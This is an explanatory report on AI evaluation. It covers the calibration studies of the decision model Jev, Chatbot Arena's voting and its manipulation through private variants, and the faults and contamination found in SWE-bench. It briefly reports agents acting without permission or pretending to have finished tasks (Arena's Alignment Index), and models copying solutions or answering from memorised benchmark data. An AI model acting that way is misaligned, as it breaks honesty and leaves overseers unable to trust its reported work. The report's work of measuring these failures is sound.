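Jev performed about as well as its two rivals overall, but clearly worse than both on the sentiment of tweets. One of its few clear leads over both was on the democracy indicators, where the models were given only a country's name and had to answer from memory. The experts' ratings were public before companies trained the three models, so their answers may partly have come from memorized ratings.

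Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, got a less favourable result. They tested Jev against 19 language models on 18 tasks with 7,977 items, and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the outcome. Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks. The median gap was 11.6 points of macro-F1, the average F1 over all categories on a scale of 100. Comparing Jev with the best model on each task sets a hard standard, because that model differed from task to task and a researcher could not have known which to pick. Jev won only at recognising features of Indian English, by 64.0 to 59.8, and chance could explain that lead.

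A model used in medicine also has to identify when a record holds too little information to answer a question. In *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Jev 1.14 and the language model Qwen Flash on 2,048 pairs of a patient record and a condition, such as a criterion for joining a trial. When each request held all the questions about one patient, the models were close on two of three datasets, with macro-F1 of 0.65 against 0.66 on one and 0.81 for both on the other. On the third, Jev scored 0.77 and Qwen 0.53, mainly because Jev identified 56% of the conditions for which the record held too little information, while Qwen identified only 10%. Jev still gave a definite answer to 61 of those 142 conditions. On a dataset of largely synthetic patient summaries, Jev again identified more of the conditions with too little information, but it was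 right about 65% of those it flagged, against 82% for Qwen.

### Speed and cost

Jev was faster than its rivals in both studies that timed them. Denney and DiGiuseppe sent one request at a time from the Netherlands and measured 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision for Jev, 0.75 to 1.04 for Luna and 0.39 to 0.87 for Qwen. In the clinical study, Jev took a median of 1.2 to 1.4 seconds to work through all the conditions for one patient, and Qwen Flash took 2.8 to 8.9.

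The savings varied far more. Ibrahim and Zaki found Jev a median of 44 times cheaper than the best language model for each task, and He and colleagues found that it cost 53% to 74% less per condition than Qwen Flash. But Denney and DiGiuseppe found that Luna was cheaper than Jev on six of seven tasks, and cost about the same on the seventh, at OpenAI's batch price, which applies when a customer can wait up to a day. Luna wrote only about four tokens per answer, so Jev could save little on output, and the same decision used 1.2 to 3.3 times as many billed input tokens on Jev. At Luna's standard price, Jev was cheaper on six of the seven tasks.

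Jev can also save money when a language model handles only the cases Jev is not confident about. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, this combination matched or beat the language model alone at a quarter to half of the cost.

### Calibration error and what an average hides

That arrangement works only if confident answers are usually right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, for example 15 bins of equal width. In each bin, the researcher takes the gap between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, and then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

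ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*a*ᵦ − *p*ᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, *a*ᵦ is the share of answers in the bin that were right, and *p*ᵦ is their average stated probability. An ECE of 0.05 means the probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average.

Deußer and colleagues' results show how much the figure depends on what goes into it:

| Answers included | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
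|---|---|---|---|
| 22 choice datasets, pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Average over 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |
| Single yes-or-no questions, pooled | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no labels per text, pooled | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Pooling datasets can hide calibration errors because overconfidence in one can cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to 1,000 answers in each of two datasets, and is right 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Each dataset has an ECE of 0.10. When they are pooled, 1,600 of the 2,000 answers are right, so the ECE is zero, even though the model's probabilities are inaccurate on both datasets.

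Overconfidence on some datasets cancelling underconfidence on others explains only a little of Jev's low pooled calibration error (ECE), since Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 choice datasets. Dataset size explains more. The plain average of the 22 calibration errors is 0.061, but weighting them by number of answers lowers it to 0.033, close to the pooled 0.028, because three large datasets on which Jev was well calibrated supply 63% of the answers. Its calibration errors were largest where it was least accurate. On a dataset that sorts short texts by emotion, it was right 58.5% of the time and its ECE was 0.279, so a buyer with hard material should expect an ECE far above 0.028.

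Jev did worst when a request asked about many labels at once, such as which of 28 emotions a comment expresses. It gave each label an average probability of 21%, but only 4% of the labels applied. It judges each label separately, so its probabilities don't account for the fact that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions.

Comparisons with other language models also gave mixed results. Denney and DiGiuseppe found Jev better calibrated than Luna on all eight reading tasks where they asked each question once, but not consistently better than Qwen. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence 16 of the 19 language models stated in words. But its median ECE was 0.157, compared with 0.066 for the best language model. When Jev was at least 90% confident, its median accuracy was 81.5%, below the 85% Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted.

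The worst result was on a task about empathy in conversations between people supporting each other. Jev's confident answers were right 38% of the time, about as often as if it had always chosen the most common category. An older, smaller model that other researchers had trained on labelled examples scored 71.6 in macro-F1, against 26.9 for Jev and 31.4 for the best language model. The labels probably follow conventions that cannot be inferred from the request, and Jev's probabilities did not reflect this.

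### Why no fixed model is calibrated for every user

Better training would not remove this problem entirely. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that calibration depends on the user's data as well as on the model. If two companies send Jev the same email with the same request, they get the same probability, even if spam is common at one and rare at the other. That probability cannot match the actual frequency at both companies.

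Suppose half of a company's 10,000 emails are spam, and Jev gives 1,000 of the 10,000 a 0.7 probability of being spam. If 70% of the emails with that score really are spam, the 1,000 include 700 spam emails and 300 legitimate ones. That is 14% of all the spam and 6% of all the legitimate mail.

At a second company, only 10% of the mail is spam, but spam and legitimate mail each look the same as at the first. Out of 10,000 emails, the same model gives a score of 0.7 to 140 of the 1,000 spam messages (14%) and 540 of the 9,000 legitimate ones (6%). Only about 21% of the emails with that score are spam, so anyone who deletes them will mostly delete legitimate messages.

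A higher score still means an email is more likely to be spam after the move. At both companies, an email scored at 0.7 is more likely to be spam than one scored at 0.4, so Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as good scores but not as good probabilities.

A user could also state in the request how common spam is, and a model that reasoned well would use that rate. Early evidence on whether Jev can do this is discouraging. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) cites a test with 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev picked face 1 every time, with an average probability of 83%, and was right on 19% of the rolls.

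### What a small local sample can repair

Users can correct the probabilities with their own labelled examples. Islam tested this on messages from Banking77. Jev was right on 97.5% of the answers it gave with full confidence, but on only 44% of those it gave with 60% to 70% confidence. Islam then fitted a temperature, a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. With 50 labelled messages, the median ECE on the remaining messages fell from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400, it fell to 0.058, so the extra labels barely improved this simple correction.

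Temperature scaling would not fix the spam example, because it only moves probabilities towards or away from 50% and can't turn 70% into 21%. Molas suggests Platt scaling, which can also shift all the scores up or down, and estimates that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to extract facts from Texas police crash reports. Adjusting its probabilities to human labels cut its calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Jev's probabilities were originally not extreme enough on this job but too extreme on Islam's bank messages, so a correction fitted to one job could make calibration worse on another.

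Local labels also help a user choose the threshold for acting on an answer. Deußer and colleagues tuned thresholds on 1,000 examples and raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 on a dataset of unfair terms of service. The same method did not improve detection of the void German clauses, because Jev did not separate them well enough from valid ones. In Islam's test, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero on 6.2% of messages, and changing the temperature or threshold cannot recover the correct answer for those messages.

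### When the wording or the format changes

Contamination can also raise a model's score on public questions. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a famous problem that asks whether someone is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. People often choose the second, which can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered this problem correctly all 500 times, but it answered an adapted version incorrectly all 500 times, with average confidence of about 95%.

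Asking one question 500 times shows little more than asking it a few times, so the follow-up, which used 30 problems of this kind, is better evidence. Jev broke the rule in 54% of the 15,000 responses.

Other results in the same study were favourable. Jev correctly answered all nine questions that had a tempting wrong answer, including three adapted ones. A customer's apparent ethnicity and gender made little difference to the prices it recommended. The order of the options had a larger effect on its choices. When Jev had to choose between removing one risk completely and reducing total harm by more, it picked the larger reduction 99.6% of the time with the options in one order and 65.6% with them in the other.

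Deußer and colleagues found a similar warning sign in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. TypeSafe itself lists arithmetic as a weakness of Jev, yet Jev scored 94.3% on the subjects that need calculation and 91.3% on the rest. Qwen scored 74.7% and 83.0% on the same two groups, so the calculation questions are not inherently easy. Jev's score stayed the same when the researchers moved the options to different letters, and fell almost to chance when they removed the question. Jev had therefore not simply memorised letters or sets of options, but it could still have memorised the questions together with their answers. The researchers think this is the most likely explanation and suggest testing it by changing the numbers in the questions.

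A program that combines several of Jev's answers needs them to be consistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Over 480 such pairs, Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.293 when the researchers read its probabilities directly and by 0.122 when it wrote them out. Jev did less well with sets of three labels of which exactly one was true. When the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A choice question avoids this because its probabilities always add up to 1.

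But the same rule causes problems when several options are correct. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions on such questions. One question asked which of two tennis players was older and offered ten passages, two of which gave the birth dates. All three models gave more than 90% to one of these passages and less than 10% to the other, although the instruction asked for every helpful passage.

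Some of this unevenness remained even when the options were identical. Munot listed the same correct option five times, so each copy should have received 20%. The gap between the highest and lowest copy averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 for the other two models, which nearly always gave the first copy the highest percentage. Even with the best threshold for each dataset, chosen with hindsight, the models found exactly the right set of options in only 34% to 64% of cases. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option usually worked worse.

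Jev also struggled when each decision affected the next, as happens in an AI agent. In text versions of household tasks, Deußer and colleagues found that it completed 35% of 134 games, against 55% for Qwen. Nearly half of its steps repeated a recent action and got the same result, although each request listed everything it had tried. In blackjack, where the visible cards are enough to determine the best move, Jev chose that move 90% of the time and Qwen 85%.

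### Ordinary language models as the baseline

Qwen's results matter because nobody had trained it specially for these decisions. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested more directly how well language models do without such training, also by reading off their probabilities for each option. On their own set of 2,352 questions, Jev scored 80.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy and calibration, Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 79.0. On seven public datasets they had not built, average accuracy was 88.0% for Jev, 88.4% for Gemma and 88.3% for Qwen.

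The result holds only for fairly large models with corrected probabilities. Gemma scored 72.9 before Geuter and colleagues fitted temperatures to correct its probabilities, and a smaller Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored only 63.6 even with fitted temperatures. Further training raised Gemma's score to 89.0. Jev stayed ahead on six tests that rely more on general knowledge, scoring 92.9% against 89.5% for the further-trained Gemma, although Jev may have seen the questions in one of those tests, MMLU.

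Reading probabilities from an ordinary model has its own weaknesses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, tested this method on 11 open models, using two tasks with 20 options each. Reversing the list of options changed about 33% of the answers. Averaging each model's probabilities over 20 different orders reduced this to 14% on one task and 18% on the other, and raised accuracy by 7 and 6 points respectively. This takes 20 readings per decision instead of one. A temperature fitted on labelled examples then cut the calibration error on one task from 0.223 to 0.088.

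How good a decision model looks therefore depends on the baseline. To see whether a purpose-built model adds anything, a tester should compare it with a language model that also answers in one step, and correct both with the same labels. In that comparison, Jev's advantage in accuracy and calibration shrinks or disappears. Jev can still be cheaper. Denney and DiGiuseppe paid 2.35 to 5.41 times as much per decision for Qwen, run through an outside host, as for Jev.

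Jev is most useful to people who have no labelled examples. For buyers who already have many, a small classifier trained on them is also worth trying. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's test on finding BBC news articles about conflict, a specialised model called ConfliBERT had an F1 of 0.68, while Jev had 0.32.

### Records from real work

Most of these studies used public datasets, which are convenient because they come with answers. Rafe and Das came closer to real work by using Texas police officers' descriptions of crashes, written in their own words, which often mention causes that the official form has no box for. They had Jev answer up to 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, at $0.154 per thousand. Jev's F1 was 0.908 when measured against 2,416 judgements by people who had not seen its answers. One leading language model scored 0.059 higher, and another's score was indistinguishable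 from Jev's.

Their study also shows why existing records can be a poor standard for judging a model's answers. Jev agreed much less with the boxes on the form than with people who had read the accounts, mainly because officers often leave a factor off the form even though they describe it in the text. Marking Jev against the form would have counted many correct answers as errors. Adding Jev's corrected answers to the official data raised the number of injury and fatal crashes linked to nine factors by 10,747 a year.

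Only one of these tests used a live queue of work. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026), by a developer who runs a price comparison product, tested Jev on 9,081 doubtful matches between a shop's products and its competitors', far more than anyone was going to check. Jev processed them in 13 minutes for $0.32, rejecting 49%, confirming 21% and leaving 30% for a person.

The developer then read 50 of the verdicts and agreed with 48. All 20 rejections in that sample were right, though a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of 10%. The same person built the system, ran it and judged the results. No other model did the same job for comparison, and the product did not yet act on the verdicts. None of the dozen tests in this section tracked what happened after a person or program acted on a decision model's answer.

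## Chat assistants: ranking by public vote

Chat assistants were a new kind of model in early 2023, and there was no agreed way to test them. Most benchmarks consisted of questions with one correct answer, but people were using assistants to draft letters, explain ideas and plan trips. To let users judge the assistants, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It is a free website where visitors compare two assistants without knowing which ones they are. The site was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, and it is now a company.

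A visitor types any request and sees answers from "Model A" and "Model B" side by side. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because thousands of strangers would not apply a marking scale in the same way. Visitors also keep writing new requests, which makes contamination less of a problem than with a fixed set of questions, and nobody has to write an answer key.

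By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and leading developers were citing its ranking. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

### From votes to scores

A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a single strength and looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

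P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ) / 400))

where *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ are the two scores. Only the difference matters. If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is 0.56, and A wins with probability 1/1.56, or 64%.

The gaps at the top are much smaller than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first in the first week of September with 1,507 points and Kimi K3 Max 12th with 1,489. Under the formula, an 18-point lead gives a win probability of 52.6%, so, leaving ties aside, voters who compared the two would prefer the 12th-placed model about 47 times in 100.

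### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In its launch text, which Willison reproduced, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard. That score was enough for second place, but the version of Maverick that people could download was a different one.

After users raised questions, the site published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. Willison quoted a statement in which the site said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The site then also ranked the downloadable version. *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that this version came 32nd, behind GPT-4o, Claude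 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but they didn't help anyone choose a model to download. The episode also drew attention to private testing before release, a practice few outsiders knew about.

### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported an audit of 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release of Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10. Developers did not have to publish these results, so they could release the variant with the best score without disclosing the others. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

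Choosing the best result inflates a score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants all have a true score of 1,400, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 measured scores will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to score about 1,420.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best one, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 |
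|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a score. With 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points. Twenty extra points would raise the win probability only from 50% to 53%, but in the September 2026 ranking they would have lifted a model from below 12th place to the top.

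Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena's operators replied that the scores' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

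The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and gave inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The method above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's estimate of the part due to luck looks about right.

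This part of the excess also shrinks as new votes come in. If a variant's score is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes and it then collects 9,000 new ones, its combined score will be only about 2 points too high. But companies announce their scores at launch, when the excess is largest.

Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer involves more than luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 30 places between the two Mavericks are probably too many for luck to explain, since 17 points covered only four places in Singh and colleagues' other test. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. It is good for users who want what Arena's voters want, but others may get a model that its developer chose for qualities they don't care about.

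### Unequal access to the data

Developers also learn from the site what voters ask, because a company that serves its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight (downloadable) models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons. For Reka, a small start-up, the highest figure was 3.3%.

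Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the paper had undercounted them. Most of this dispute is about categories. The paper counted another 41 models separately as fully open-source, with 8.9% of the data, and adding them to its other group of open models gives 38.6%.

Past prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. In the sample that Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January. To see how much the data could help, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the grader, and on the exam questions of MMLU:

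| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. On Arena's scale, that rise would be worth about 200 points. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the experiment does not show what would happen on the live site. ArenaHard's ranking of models closely matches Arena's, but training for one may not raise the score on the other by the same amount.

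Singh and colleagues interpret the result as overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of the test instead of improving in general. MMLU scores can't settle this, because a model could become a much better chat partner without answering more exam questions correctly. Arena's rankings are more useful to a buyer whose prompts resemble those on the site. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena's visitors tend to be developers and that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters. One published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company that wants summaries of long contracts would learn little from votes on such prompts.

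The mix of prompts also changes, which is a problem for the Bradley-Terry model because it gives each model a single strength for all tasks. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. A model removed from the site early was never tested on the newer mix, but its old results still affect the scores of the models it was compared with. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models, changing the mix of tasks halfway through and withdrawing one model at that point changed the final ranking. On the real site, they found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired.

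### What voters reward

Voters prefer longer answers. To separate length from quality, the operators added style to the Bradley-Terry calculation, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. (LMSYS was the research group that ran the site.) The probability that A wins now depends on the difference in strength plus a term for each difference in style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*ᴀ − *β*ʙ + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + …))

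Here *β* is a model's strength, each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each *γ* is the weight that voters give to that difference. For length, *z* is based on the difference between the two word counts divided by their sum, so it is much larger for 40 words against 20 than for 520 against 500. The calculation estimates strengths and weights together, and the ranking uses only the strengths.

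Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold type had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. A model whose answer is one unit of *z* longer (one standard deviation, if *z* is scaled in the usual way) beats an equally strong model 56% of the time. This is an advantage of 43 points, twice the gain from luck when testing 27 variants. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

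Tone also affects votes. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of answers (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Most of that advantage probably came from other features, because the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.029 once the calculation also included length and formatting. Emojis had almost no effect. In the adjusted ranking, the experimental Maverick dropped and Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

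Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational and that longer answers may be better, for example when they explain each step of a solution. In such cases, the adjusted ranking gives the model too little credit. Style control also doesn't adjust for votes given to wrong answers that voters believed.

### Votes and usefulness

Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is good evidence that visitors read the answers and do not vote at random. But the experts also judged the text of the answers, and neither group reported whether a letter got a reply or advice worked. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to spot confident mistakes and vote against them. The warmth experiment in the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that a preference for a friendly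 tone may even favour less reliable models.

The largest study of the votes supports using them to rank models but not to measure satisfaction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The same voters became harsher over time. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, so voters still agreed on which model was better. The researchers adjusted for the language and difficulty of the prompts, but they did not have the text, so changes in what people asked may still have affected the results.

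The models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, a gain of 220 points by the formula. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons at the start of this period and 20.6% at the end. A higher score shows that a model beats older ones, but not that users are satisfied more often.

### Arena in late 2026

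Arena has changed many of its methods since the dispute. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 Arena began to limit frequently repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and to give more weight to comparisons between models that appear less often. In September 2025 it started to discard votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. It also began to label models that developers had tested privately as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model.

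The rules on private testing changed less. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and receive conversation data. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and limit the number of variants tested at once, for example to three. The policy addresses a repeat of the Llama 4 episode only when a developer wants a score for a model that is available early on Arena. The developer must then confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

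Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that every major AI lab used Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This gives Arena a commercial interest in good relations with the companies whose models it ranks. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, by late October the default ranking included style control and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first. IT之家 tells readers that the scores reflect preference rather than ability, and that models within the margin of error are tied. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first.

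Arena has also moved closer to ordinary use. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its normal single-model chats into comparisons, which brings in longer and harder requests. In these comparisons, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases in the same way as for style.

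In June, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks with tools. It is based on what happens during a session, such as whether users download the files or complain. The first versions of these measures had faults. One, called Steerability, counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the measure in September.

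In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents do things without permission or pretend to have finished a task. The first version relied on users' objections. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena revised the index in November because users miss many such failures, and now has language models from several companies read whole sessions. Measured failure rates generally rose, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

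## Coding agents: passing tests and doing useful work

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software project, where it reads files, edits code and runs commands. Testing it is easier than testing a chat assistant, because a computer can run the code and check what it does. But companies that pay for coding agents also want changes that the people in charge of a project will accept, and more finished software. Researchers have measured all three, and found smaller gains in accepted changes than in working code, and smaller gains still in finished software.

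### How SWE-bench makes a task

The best-known benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. Users report bugs or request features there in posts called issues. A programmer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. Each SWE-bench task pairs a resolved issue with the pull request that resolved it.

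The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but it does not see the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that these come in two sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The second set contains tests that pass both before and after the human fix, so they show whether the agent broke something else. An agent completes the task only if its code passes every test in both sets.

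The original SWE-bench had many bad tasks. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests failed because of how the computer was set up. OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to check 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon made the score a standard part of their model announcements.

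### Faults in the tests

Some faults make the score too high. A bug report may include the code that fixes the bug, which the agent can then copy. A weak test may check only the example in the report, so a fix that fails on other inputs still passes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on AI agents, cites audits that found leaked solutions, weak tests and contamination. Auditors have also found faulty graders in tests of web agents.

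Other faults make the score too low. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, usually because the tests checked for details that were missing from the issue. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests also covered two others that the same pull request had fixed.

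The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks in the audit. That is 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If the remaining tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced that setting. If the model solved all 31 tasks from memory, this added 6.2 percentage points to its score, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

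OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI sells coding agents and competes on this benchmark, but it had little to gain from exposing faults in the 500 tasks because it had selected them itself.

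OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's new audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers counted 249 in another.

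Those counts make the score of 80.3% look suspicious. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak, which would raise a model's score. Excluding those tasks, about 23% to 25% of the full set had tests or instructions that could make correct work fail. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, similarly found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable as written. A model that relied only on the instructions would therefore have had to solve nearly every sound task to score roughly 75% to 85%. Lucky guesses or copied solutions could have raised the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

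### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what the code does. Maintainers also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and changes no more than necessary. To see how much this matters, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review agents' code for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests.

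The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they would in normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The standard error of the gap was 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

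Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. About 11 of those points come from the workplace, because maintainers are strict and inconsistent with human code too. The other 24 come from the tests and the models. Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which were the models' faults and which the tests could not detect.

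Maintainer review also showed a difference between models that the test scores did not. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Claude models.

The main result is fairly robust. The 68% is based on only 47 human fixes, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, but changing it by that much moves the gap by only three or four points. To check whether the tests had rejected good work, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 issues. They found a valid fix for only one issue.

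The conditions were also less realistic because each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the code. METR thinks better instructions or feedback could fix many of the problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' work look better. An earlier METR review used larger changes, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

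### FrontierCode

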